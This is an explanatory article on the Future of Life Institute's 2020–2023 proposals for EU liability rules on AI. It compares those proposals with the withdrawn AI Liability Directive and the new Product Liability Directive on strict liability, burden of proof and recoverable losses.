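# The Future of Life Institute's proposals on EU liability rules for AI, and what became of them

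## What FLI asked the EU to do, and when

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US-based non-profit, with European operations since 2021, that works on risks from advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence. Between 2020 and 2023 it advised the European Commission, the body that drafts EU law, on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Its main paper, the *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022), asked that those behind high-risk and general-purpose AI systems pay for harm whether or not they had been careless, and that defendants in cases about any other AI system have to prove they were not at fault. The Commission had proposed a milder law, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), and withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running file on the proposal. That leaves, at EU level, the new Product Liability Directive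 (PLD), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which explicitly counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on the safety and transparency of AI, sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk because of their use, for instance in recruitment or credit scoring. FLI defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can do, or be adapted to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. The AI Act sets duties for the firms that build and use such systems, but it does not provide compensation for the people they harm, which is a matter for liability law.

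### Strict and fault-based liability

Under fault-based liability, a defendant pays only if it intentionally or negligently broke a duty of care. The claimant normally has to prove the damage, the fault and the causal link between them. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove fault, and the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. European countries have long applied strict liability to particular things and activities, such as motor vehicles, explosives, animals and nuclear power, though the details differ by country.

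The burden of proof also matters a lot. It determines which side must prove a fact and loses if it cannot. Lawmakers can help claimants by shifting this burden while keeping the regime fault-based. With a reversed burden of proof, the court assumes fault from the start and the defendant must disprove it. A rebuttable presumption helps the claimant less, because the court assumes a fact only after the claimant has met certain conditions, and the defendant may then disprove it.

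In 2022, FLI used the example of a health chatbot that encourages a patient to self-harm. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the patient would have to show that the developer was negligent, perhaps in how it tested the system. If the burden of proof were reversed, the developer would have to show that its testing was careful enough. Under strict liability, the patient would have to prove only the harm and that the chatbot caused it, however careful the testing was.

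EU law has contained a form of strict liability for four decades. Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), which still governs products already on the market, makes producers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Defective products*, the claimant must prove actual damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The strict liability FLI later requested for high-risk and general-purpose AI was broader because it did not require claimants to show a defect.

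The full text of the directive, which the Irish Statute Book's *Liability For Defective Products Act, 1991* (1991) reproduces in a schedule, contains several other provisions that FLI wanted to change:

- "Product" means movable goods and electricity, which left it unclear whether software on its own was a product at all.
- Under the development risk defence, a producer escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may choose not to allow this defence.
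- A producer also escapes if the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. FLI called this the later defect defence.
- The damage that counts is death, personal injury, and damage to private property above a threshold of 500 ECU (the unit of account that came before the euro). Non-material harm, meaning harm without a direct money loss, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, is left to national law.

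### The two proposals of September 2022

On 28 September 2022 the Commission published two proposals on liability. The first was for a new PLD to replace the 1985 Directive. It kept the principle of liability without fault and the old directive's purpose, which the Commission described as compensating people who suffer physical injury or damage to property because of defective products. The second, the AILD, covered claims that depend on fault. Article 1, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces it, limits the AILD to common rules for these claims on the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and on the burden of proof. National law would still have decided most other questions, including which losses could be compensated.

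Two examples show the division. If faulty software makes a robot lawnmower injure a child, the PLD applies, and the family can sue the manufacturer over a defective product. If an employer's recruitment software rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, there is no physical injury or property damage, and her claim would be that someone behaved wrongfully. If she brought that claim under national fault-based law, the AILD would have helped her get evidence and prove causation. Fernandez (2023), in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, described the PLD and the AILD as complementary and without overlap. FLI also saw the AILD as filling gaps in the PLD proposal, because companies as well as individuals could use it and it allowed for a broader range of losses.

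The 1985 Directive also differed from the AILD in being a maximum harmonisation directive, which stops member states from setting stronger rules within its field. The AILD would have set a minimum, so claimants could still have relied on national rules that favoured them more, including a reversed burden of proof where one existed.

### FLI's requests before the proposals, 2020 and 2021

FLI had taken up liability two years earlier, in its response to the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI. One of the ten recommendations in its *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* (2020) was to restrict the development risk and later defect defences for AI systems that go on learning after sale. FLI gave the example of an office cleaning robot that adapts to each customer's premises. Over time, the units in use come to differ considerably, and the producer knows little about what each has learned.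 FLI argued that because everyone knows such a system may develop in unforeseen ways, its producer should not be able to plead that the defect was undiscoverable. It accepted some exceptions, such as when a customer negligently disconnects the system from safety updates.

FLI set out its views on product liability most fully in August 2021, in *FLI Feedback on new EU rules for AI liability*. Claire Boine, its in-house expert on AI law, wrote the paper in reply to the Commission's inception impact assessment of 30 June, an early outline of the options for a new law. According to Linklaters' *Product Liability and AI (Part 2)*, an evaluation of the 1985 Directive had prompted the assessment. Boine went through the Commission's options by number. She supported extending the directive to non-material harm, in which she included privacy infringements, loss of data, environmental damage and the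 loss of a chance, as when an algorithm deprives someone of a job opportunity. She wanted the burden of proof reversed, because a consumer can hardly prove a design defect in an opaque system. She also asked the Commission to remove the development risk defence, which FLI had asked in 2020 only to limit for self-learning systems.

Boine also asked for a threshold lower than 500 euros, arguing that an AI system might cause a small loss to each of many people. The 1985 Directive applies the threshold only to property damage, so a person with a physical injury never had to meet it, but she described it as if it applied to every claim. Her argument still holds for small property losses, and it would have mattered more if the directive had come to cover lost data.

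FLI also made two requests that went beyond the Commission's options. The first was to ban contract clauses that pass producers' responsibility to users, who may click through a long agreement without noticing what they have given up. Article 12 of the 1985 Directive already forbade producers to limit or exclude their liability to people injured by defective products, so a ban could have added protection only for other kinds of claim. The second request was more novel. FLI wanted individuals to have a right not to be subjected to AI systems that the AI Act prohibits or that fail the requirements for their level of risk. Anyone harmed by such a system, materially or otherwise, could have sued its producer or provider directly, so enforcement of the AI Act would not have rested with public authorities alone.

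Strict liability for AI as such was only a small part of the 2021 document. Boine favoured fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof in national laws on the operators and users of AI, and wrote that fault-based liability gives companies an incentive to put safety first. Near the end she endorsed a 2019 recommendation to the Commission from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies that anyone who operates a technology with an increased risk of harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces, should be strictly liable. Fifteen months later FLI had moved that idea to the top of its list and extended it well beyond robots.

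### The November 2022 paper and the 2023 update

The Commission opened a consultation on the AILD proposal on 3 October 2022, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on possible remedies for citizens* (2022) reported. Cooley's *New EU liability rules proposed for artificial intelligence* (2022) gave the closing date as 28 November. FLI responded with a position paper, which its website dates 29 November 2022 and credits to the institute itself.

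The Future of Life Institute (FLI) welcomed the proposal but thought it too weak to protect victims, and made four recommendations. The first was strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose systems, chiefly because courts would struggle to decide how much care such systems require. The second was fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof for all other AI systems. Third, FLI wanted EU law, rather than each member state, to define the losses a claimant can recover, and to include non-material harm and harm to society, such as election interference. Fourth, it asked for clear rules on which of the many firms behind an AI system is liable. The Commission's text used the terms "defendant", "provider" and "user" but did not specify which firms could be held liable. FLI proposed that the operator with the most control over the risk should pay and be able to recover money from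 the others.

The European Parliament had also called for strict liability, asking the Commission in October 2020 to impose it on operators of high-risk AI. FLI added general-purpose systems to that request, and they became the main subject of its next paper.

FLI published Angelica Fernandez's update in a full version and a summary on 28 November 2023, a year after the Commission's consultation closed. In the summary, *FLI AI Liability Directive*, Fernandez (2023) gave the continuing negotiations on the AI Act and the new PLD as the reason for returning to the subject. She still asked for strict liability for general-purpose systems, but now proposed fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof for other high-risk systems. She also asked that the AILD explicitly cover open-source AI systems, commercial or not, and repeated the request on non-material harm, adding "systemic" harm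 to it.

| Kind of AI system | FLI's request in 2022 | FLI's request in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Strict liability | Strict liability |
| High-risk but not general-purpose | Strict liability | Fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof (one passage still has strict liability) |
| All others | Fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof | Fault-based liability, with a presumption of fault after a breach of AI Act safety rules |

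The change would have mattered to someone who missed out on a job because of a program built only to rank applications. Under the 2022 request, the developer's care would not have mattered, but under the 2023 request the developer could have avoided liability by proving that it had taken the required care. A general-purpose system used for the same task would have stayed under strict liability. FLI also changed who would have to disprove fault, from the "operator" in 2022, a broad term that included users, importers and distributors, to the provider in 2023, meaning the developer, as the party able to reduce harm at the lowest cost.

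Fernandez justified the milder rule by noting that narrow high-risk systems do not necessarily learn and act autonomously as general-purpose ones do, and that the AI Act would regulate them strictly anyway. She cited the Act's risk-based approach, which FLI had cited a year earlier to place high-risk systems under the stricter rule.

The 2023 text is not fully consistent about which systems should face strict liability. In the full version, Fernandez introduced her arguments as reasons for applying it to "both high-risk AI systems and GPAIS" (general-purpose AI systems). But the arguments are all about general-purpose systems, and the matching sentence in the summary mentions only those. The section on high-risk systems also plainly puts them under fault-based liability, so the phrase is probably left over from the 2022 position.

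A second inconsistency matters more in practice. In the summary, Fernandez recommended reversing the burden of proof for narrow high-risk systems without further conditions. The full version recommends this only "when there is non-compliance with the AI Act safety requirements". Under that wording, the claimant would first have to prove a breach of the AI Act, so what FLI called a reversed burden would in effect be a rebuttable presumption. It is also unclear how lower-risk systems would be treated. The full version recommends a presumption of fault if they break the AI Act's safety rules, but in the summary Fernandez proposed that the liability regime should not depend on the Act's high-risk category, because some harmful systems might fall outside it.

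FLI does not appear to have filed a separate response to the 2022 PLD proposal, though other bodies did. The European Law Institute, for example, sent comments on 9 December 2022 (*ELI Provides Feedback on the European Commission’s Proposal*, 2022). FLI's views on product liability therefore come from its 2021 feedback and from remarks in the two later papers. Those remarks mostly treat the PLD proposal as a model for the AILD. In 2022 FLI pointed out that the PLD proposal named the firms that could be liable and gave one definition of damage for the whole EU, while the AILD did neither. A year later Fernandez cited with approval the PLD proposal's provisions on joint liability and contract terms. Her main objection was to its exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which she feared would become a precedent for AI.

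## Who should pay: strict liability and the developers of general-purpose AI

### The argument for strict liability

In a negligence claim, the court has to decide how much care was enough. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute argued that courts cannot do this reliably for AI, because the technology changes quickly, nobody yet understands its risks well, and judges know less about it than developers do. Under strict liability, the court does not have to set a standard of care. The developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to work out for itself which precautions are worth their cost.

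An obvious reply is that courts already decide disputes about complex technology, such as patent cases, with the help of expert witnesses. Fernandez answered in 2023 that even experts in machine learning would struggle to explain why a large model produced a particular output. This only partly answers the objection, because negligence depends mostly on what the developer did, such as how it tested the system, and a court can judge much of that without knowing how the model works inside. The difficulty of explaining an output matters more for causation, which the claimant would also have to prove under strict liability. Fernandez pointed out, more convincingly, that the field had no accepted standards of care for general-purpose systems, so an expert witness would have had little to measure a developer against. This argument weakens as such standards develop.

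Fernandez added an argument from a 2021 report by the economists and lawyers Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz. Some activities remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. Careful drivers still have accidents, and more driving means more accidents, but a driver who pays only for negligence has no financial reason to drive less. Strict liability affects how much people do an activity as well as how carefully they do it.

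Suppose a developer earns €1 million a year from an AI system, after paying for every precaution a court would require. Even with those precautions, the system causes an expected €2 million of harm a year to other people.

| Rule | Expected compensation | Result for the developer | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | None | €1 million profit | Carries on |
| Fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof | None, if it can prove its care | €1 million profit, less the cost of proof | Carries on |
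| Strict liability | €2 million | €1 million loss | Stops, or finds a way to make the system safer |

Suppose that a new kind of testing would cost €300,000 and cut the expected harm from €1 million to €500,000, but that no court would yet call a developer negligent for leaving it out. Under strict liability, the developer would be €200,000 better off doing the testing. Under either fault-based rule, it would be €300,000 better off skipping it.

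The example depends on some assumptions. If users gain €3 million a year beyond what they pay, the original system is worth €2 million a year to society on balance, but strict liability would shut it down unless the developer could raise its prices. Strict liability can also fail to deter. If the €2 million of expected harm is really a one-in-ten chance of a €20 million accident, a company with €3 million in assets can lose only that amount. Its expected payments are therefore only €300,000, so it keeps running the system. Compulsory insurance could correct this if premiums reflected the risk, but FLI mentioned insurance in 2022 only as part of a European Parliament plan that the Commission could take inspiration from.

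### FLI's precedents and the Commission's refusal

FLI cited as precedents the strict liability that already applies to fireworks, hunting and tree felling, activities the law permits although some danger remains. It also quoted the 2019 report of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which favoured strict liability for digital technologies that typically cause significant harm "comparable to the risks already subject to strict liability". A delivery robot on a pavement meets that test fairly easily, but it is harder to see how recruitment software does, although the AI Act classes it as high-risk and FLI's 2022 request covered it.

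Parliament's request of October 2020 was more detailed. In the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution that members passed by 626 votes to 25, they asked for a regulation with the following rules:

- Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable. An annex would list these systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.
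- Operators of all other systems would face a presumption of fault, which they could rebut by proving that they had met their duty of care. A system not yet assessed would still come under strict liability if it caused repeated serious incidents.
- If a system had several operators, each would be liable for the whole loss and could recover from the others according to how much control each had over the risk.
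- Operators of high-risk systems would have to hold liability insurance.

This is close to FLI's 2022 position, but Parliament defined "high-risk" differently. It meant autonomous systems that could harm people at random, such as people on a public square, as opposed to patients who have agreed to an operation. The AI Act's category, which FLI used, includes systems that assess known individuals, such as applicants for a job or a loan. Parliament also focused on operators. These included "backend operators", companies that continuously define a system's features and supply data and support, which could describe a model developer. But if a backend operator was also the producer, Parliament generally left claims against it to product liability law, unless it was the system's only operator. The resolution therefore gives FLI good support for strict liability for dangerous AI, but less for applying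 it to the developer of a model that other firms use.

FLI's remaining precedent was the Commission's public consultation of 2021–22, which drew 233 responses. According to the explanatory memorandum to the AILD, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses that responded considered it disproportionate. Respondents chose to take part, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in the EU as a whole.

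The Commission refused because national legal traditions differed and because the products that might justify strict liability, those that could endanger the life, health or property of the public at large, were "not yet widely available on the market". FLI quoted both reasons in a footnote. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month as FLI's paper, and general-purpose systems were soon very widely used. That did not by itself prove the Commission wrong, because its description seems to fit driverless vehicles and drones better than chatbots.

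The Commission postponed the decision on strict liability. Its impact assessment compared three options: easing the burden of proof, doing so while also introducing strict liability for particularly risky uses of AI, or easing the burden of proof first and reconsidering strict liability later. The Commission preferred the third. Article 5 of the AILD set the review for five years after the deadline for national laws, and the Commission would have had to consider compulsory insurance at the same time. Member states would have had two years to pass those laws, so the review would have come about seven years after the directive entered into force. The Commission withdrew the whole proposal, including the review, in 2025.

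### Why FLI wanted to cover general-purpose developers

In 2022 FLI argued for including general-purpose systems mainly because they can produce outputs and show abilities their developers did not expect, and because they often sit at the start of a supply chain, so one flaw can spread to many products. A hospital, a bank and a tutoring company may all build services on the same model, and none can inspect how the developer trained it.

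FLI's definition of a general-purpose system covers both a chatbot that the public uses directly and a model that other firms build on. In 2023 Fernandez added a threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs when training a model. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times FLI's figure. In its July 2025 guidelines, however, the Commission used 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text, speech, images or video.

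FLI would have made Meta strictly liable for Llama 2, which Fernandez listed among the covered systems, even though the model was well below the AI Act's training-compute threshold for systemic risk. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

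Fernandez was particularly concerned about small European firms that build on models from large foreign developers. If a customer sues such a firm, it may have to answer for a model's behaviour that it did not create and cannot explain. She examined the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI as they stood in 2023. All five supplied their services "as is", with no guarantee of quality or accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damage. OpenAI also capped what it would pay at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, Anthropic at the greater of $100 and six months' payments, Google at six months' payments, and Inflection at $100. Meta's clause gave no figure.

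The survey is good evidence of what developers wanted, but weaker evidence of how far the clauses would protect them. Several of the clauses applied only as far as the law allowed, and Fernandez acknowledged that courts do not always enforce them. A contract between a developer and its customer also cannot normally bind a third party whom the system injures. The clauses matter most to the downstream firm, which may have to compensate the injured person but be able to recover only $100 from the developer.

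Fernandez therefore asked for a ban on such exclusions and caps, and for joint liability between the developer and the firms further down the chain. The injured person could claim the full amount from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves. She suggested that a developer's share should depend partly on what it knew about the risk, and that its model card, which describes the model's abilities and dangers, could serve as evidence. OpenAI, for example, had warned that GPT-4 could give advice on planning attacks and write insecure code. But a developer could then reduce its share by investigating or disclosing less, unless the law required it to investigate risks and disclose them.

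Fernandez also wanted to cover open-source models, including non-commercial ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The developer of a closed model can update it or cut off a user who abuses it. She would have allowed a narrow exemption for academic research if the researchers kept the weights secure and accepted outside audits, which would rule out most of what people ordinarily mean by open source.

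### Would strict liability hold back innovation?

The businesses that opposed strict liability in the consultation were also wary of a complete shift in the burden of proof. The Commission largely agreed. In its memorandum, it rejected even a reversed burden of proof because greater liability might hamper innovation and slow the uptake of AI. Some critics thought the AILD itself went too far. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2023) listed a possible "detrimental impact on innovation" among the concerns of stakeholders and academics.

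FLI replied that liability can encourage innovation. Developers gain more from inventing safer systems if they pay for the harm that unsafe ones cause, and clear rules make legal costs easier to predict. The Commission's own evidence gives some support for the point about clarity. In a 2020 survey of European companies, 43% of those that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, making it the most common external one. Many of these companies would buy AI rather than develop it, so a rule that put more of the cost on developers might reassure them.

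For its claim about investment, FLI cited a 2018 study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?*, but the study's main finding is evidence against that claim. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, American patients whose implants had failed began to sue DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in them. Large suppliers responded by withdrawing from the market for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants then fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. They found no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents for polymers.

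That is awkward for FLI because its proposal has a similar structure. DuPont sold a general-purpose material to many industries, and implants brought in too little money to justify the legal risk. A model developer that earns little from medical apps might likewise forbid medical uses or charge much more for them, and the small downstream firms that FLI wanted to protect would lose their supplier.

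The study undermines FLI's suggestion that more liability for developers would be good for the firms that depend on them, but it does not settle the matter. Much of the suppliers' burden was the cost and uncertainty of defending lawsuits, which a clear rule could reduce, although strict liability would add the cost of compensation. A count of patents also leaves out the injuries that liability prevents.

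Insurance could spread the cost, but Parliament acknowledged in 2020 that insurers had too little data on AI to design suitable policies, and that high premiums could hold back research. It wanted the law to set the amounts of compensation, which would have made the risk easier to price. Fernandez opposed any cap on the liability of developers of general-purpose or high-risk systems. Unlimited liability would have protected victims more fully, but made it harder for small developers to find insurance.

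### Who is liable under the new Product Liability Directive

The PLD (the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) is much clearer than the AILD was about whom to sue. It originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive covers those from before that date, so neither covered products launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

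The main defendant is the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product or puts their name on it. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Depending on the case, an injured person can also sue:

- the manufacturer of a defective component that made the whole product defective;
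- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if the manufacturer is outside it, or the company that stores and ships the product if there is neither;
- a distributor, and sometimes an online platform, if no liable firm in the EU can be found and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month;
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others.

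If several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them. FLI had asked for the same rule in 2023.

A model built into another firm's product very probably counts as a component. The definition covers any intangible item that a manufacturer integrates into or connects to a product, as well as digital services that the product needs to function, so it should also include a model that an app reaches over the internet. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* likewise says that the developer of a model that steers a car would be liable alongside the carmaker, unless the model was free and open-source.

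As a component maker, the developer would still escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the design of the finished product, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. For example, if a start-up turned a general-purpose model into a health adviser and removed its warnings about self-harm, the developer could argue that the start-up's design caused the danger. The more widely usable a model is, the more often its developer will be able to argue this.

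FLI's request on contract terms became law only in part. Article 15 prevents a firm from limiting or excluding its liability to an injured person by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a PLD claim. But the article does not protect a downstream firm that pays the claim and then tries to recover the money from the developer. That recovery is mainly a matter for national law. The PLD's one specific rule on contracts limiting such recovery lets a manufacturer waive its right to recover from a micro or small software company whose component it uses. FLI was worried about the opposite case, a large supplier with a small customer.

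The PLD also keeps the exemption that FLI opposed for non-commercial open-source software. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less certain whether the exemption covers models that large companies give away, because a free product can still be part of a commercial activity. Fernandez regarded Llama 2 as commercial for a similar reason, and a court might well agree.

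FLI had more success with the defences it criticised in 2020 and 2021. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the product went on the market, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The recitals include machine-learning algorithms in this exception and add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The maker of the cleaning robot in FLI's example could therefore no longer avoid liability by showing that the robot learned its dangerous behaviour at a customer's office. If the owner negligently failed to install an update, a court may reduce the compensation, a rule similar to an exception FLI had accepted.

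The development risk defence remains in a narrower form. The manufacturer must prove that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, and the recitals apply this test to the whole period in which the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still update its model keeps that control, so it should not be able to rely on what scientists knew at launch if they discovered the problem a year later. Article 11 is worded more loosely, referring to the time of launch "or" the period of control, so a defendant may try to argue that only knowledge at launch counts. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific types of product if they can show a public interest. FLI had wanted to abolish the defence, which remains available for the sudden, unforeseen abilities that worried FLI most.

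Even without that defence, liability under the PLD would be narrower than what FLI requested, because it covers only defective products. A health chatbot might, for example, give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, at a time when no developer can do better. Under FLI's rule, the developer would pay for every resulting injury. Under the PLD, a court would first have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a safer chatbot, and if not, the developer would pay nothing. FLI had wanted to spare the courts a similar judgement about acceptable risk.

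It also weakens the incentive to limit a risky activity. If defects caused only €500,000 of the €2 million of harm in the earlier example, the developer would pay that amount, keep the other €500,000 of its profit and continue the activity. Member states cannot correct this by making liability for defects stricter, because the PLD sets both a minimum and a maximum. But the PLD still allows national liability on grounds other than a defect, so a national parliament could make the operators of dangerous AI systems strictly liable.

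## What an injured person must prove, and which losses count

### Why proof is difficult

Once an injured person knows whom to sue, she needs evidence, and the defendant usually has most of it. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute pointed out that she may not know which code or input caused the harm. Hardware makers, software developers, data suppliers and the firm using the system may all have contributed. In the institute's 2021 feedback, Boine had also described a problem that access to the model would not solve. An applicant who suspects that an algorithm rejected her because she is a woman has to compare her result with those of other applicants, and she doesn't have their data.

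Boine also cited research on how rarely people use the existing rules, which identified only 798 claims under EU product liability law from 2000 to 2016, or about 47 a year for the whole EU. The figure is weak evidence about AI, because few products of that period contained it. It probably also misses many claims settled privately. Difficulty of proof is only one possible reason for the low number, since legal costs and the 500-euro threshold for property damage may also have put people off.

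### Disclosure, presumptions and a full reversal

Court-ordered disclosure gives a claimant evidence, while a presumption or a reversed burden changes what the claimant has to prove. Suppose a lender's scoring system gives a woman a poor credit score. Court-ordered disclosure would let her see the system's training data, but she would still have to use it to prove her case. Under a rebuttable presumption, she might have to prove that the training data broke the law, and the court would then assume that the data had affected her score. Under a reversed burden, she would not have to prove anything about the data.

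In 2023, Fernandez defined a full reversal of the burden of proof as a rule under which the victim "bears no burden". FLI's 2022 request was narrower. Operators would have had to disprove fault, but the claimant would presumably still have had to prove her loss. Fernandez would also have let a provider escape liability by proving that the output did not cause the damage, which suggests she wanted courts to presume causation as well.

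### What the AILD would have required

Under Article 3 of the Commission's AILD proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. People could have requested this before suing, to find out whether they had a case, but only if the company had already refused to provide the evidence and they had enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. Once a lawsuit had begun, the court could have ordered a company outside the case to disclose evidence only if the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. The court would have had to limit any order to what was necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

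If a defendant disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care. Refusing the claimant's earlier, private request would not have led to this presumption.

Article 4 contained a separate presumption about causation. The court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one, if three conditions were met:

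1. The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it after a disobeyed disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a failure to file documents with a regulator would not have counted in an injury case.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

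Further conditions depended on the defendant. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system had to show that the provider had breached the AI Act's rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. If the defendant was a professional user of the system, such as a bank, the claimant had to show that it had ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data. Either defendant could have blocked the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link without it.

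For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. It applied to someone using AI privately only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set operating conditions that they were required and able to set. Any defendant could rebut the presumption.

The claimant would therefore still have had to prove fault, unless the defendant disobeyed a court, and would always have had to prove that the output caused the damage. Under FLI's scheme, the court would have assumed fault without any of these conditions.

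The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" and illustrated its limits with a hypothetical bank robbery. The bank runs face-recognition software on its security footage. Only a quarter of the images in the software's training data showed women, and it wrongly identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as the robber. The bank's system automatically freezes her accounts, so she misses payments and loses her home.

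If Ms Smith proved that the training data broke the AI Act, the court would presume that this breach led to the false match, and the developer would have to pay for experts to show otherwise. But she would first need an expert of her own to prove the breach. Her claim against the bank would be harder. The bank's fault was that nobody checked the match. Since a check would have come after the software produced the match, it would not have changed the output, and the bank could easily rebut the presumption. Hacker argued that the court should instead presume a link between the missing check and the damage. He seems right, since Article 4 listed a user's failure to monitor the system among the faults.

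Hacker also criticised Article 3 for covering only high-risk systems, which under the draft AI Act did not include driverless cars. He thought its plausibility test was too demanding, because claimants often cannot gather enough evidence to meet a similar test in EU discrimination law. He proposed requiring only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, except when the claimant was a competitor who might be after trade secrets.

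Businesses had the opposite concern and opposed reversing the burden of proof. According to the Commission's memorandum, they also reacted negatively to presumptions that a defendant cannot rebut. They, and especially smaller firms, were more willing to accept an easing of the burden, so their recorded objections were mainly to stronger measures than those in the AILD. One can still reasonably argue that even a rebuttable presumption goes too far. If nobody can explain why a model produced an output, the developer may be unable to rebut the presumption and could have to pay for harm that its carelessness did not cause. The AILD would have reduced this risk by requiring both fault and a reasonable likelihood that the fault influenced the output before a court could presume causation.

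### What the PLD requires

Article 10 of the European Union's directive keeps the 1985 Directive's starting point that the claimant must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but not fault.

The disclosure rule in Article 9 is broader than the AILD's because it applies to every product, including AI systems that are not high-risk. A claimant with a plausible case can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also make the defendant present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This partly addresses another of Hacker's concerns, that claimants and judges would receive technical documents written for experts. But whether people can get evidence before they sue depends on national law, because the PLD gives them no such right. Defendants can request evidence too, so a chatbot's developer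 might ask for a patient's medical records.

Article 10 then makes proof easier. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. This includes a product that lacks legally required logs.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

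Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

Article 10(4) is likely to matter most for AI. It applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage, and the court presumes whichever the claimant has shown to be likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under them, the claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works. The defendant can contest all of this and rebut any presumption.

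This is still less than FLI requested in 2021, when Boine asked for a reversed burden in product liability claims. EU legislators wrote in the recitals that they were "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Suppose that after full disclosure, experts on both sides put the chance that a system was defective at 30%. The claimant would probably lose under the PLD because a defect was not likely, but she would probably win with a reversed burden because the producer could not prove the system was safe.

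### Which losses count

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted a single EU definition of recoverable losses because national laws differ. According to the Commission's impact assessment, which FLI relied on, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Spain, Hungary and Slovenia compensate non-material harm on the same footing as material harm. Italy, Germany, Poland, Austria, the Netherlands, Estonia, Lithuania and the Nordic countries compensate it only where a law expressly says so. FLI concluded that a person discriminated against by a credit-scoring system might be able to claim in one country but not in another.

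The PLD has one list of recoverable damage for the whole EU, but it leaves out much of what FLI wanted to add.

| Loss | Treatment under the PLD |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Covered |
| Psychological harm | Covered if it is medically recognised damage to health |
| Property | Covered, even if the owner also uses it for work. The defective product itself and property used only for work are excluded |
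| Data | Covered if destroyed or corrupted, but not if the owner uses the data for work, even partly |
| Discrimination or loss of privacy | Not covered by itself |
| Pure money loss, such as a more expensive loan | Not covered by itself |

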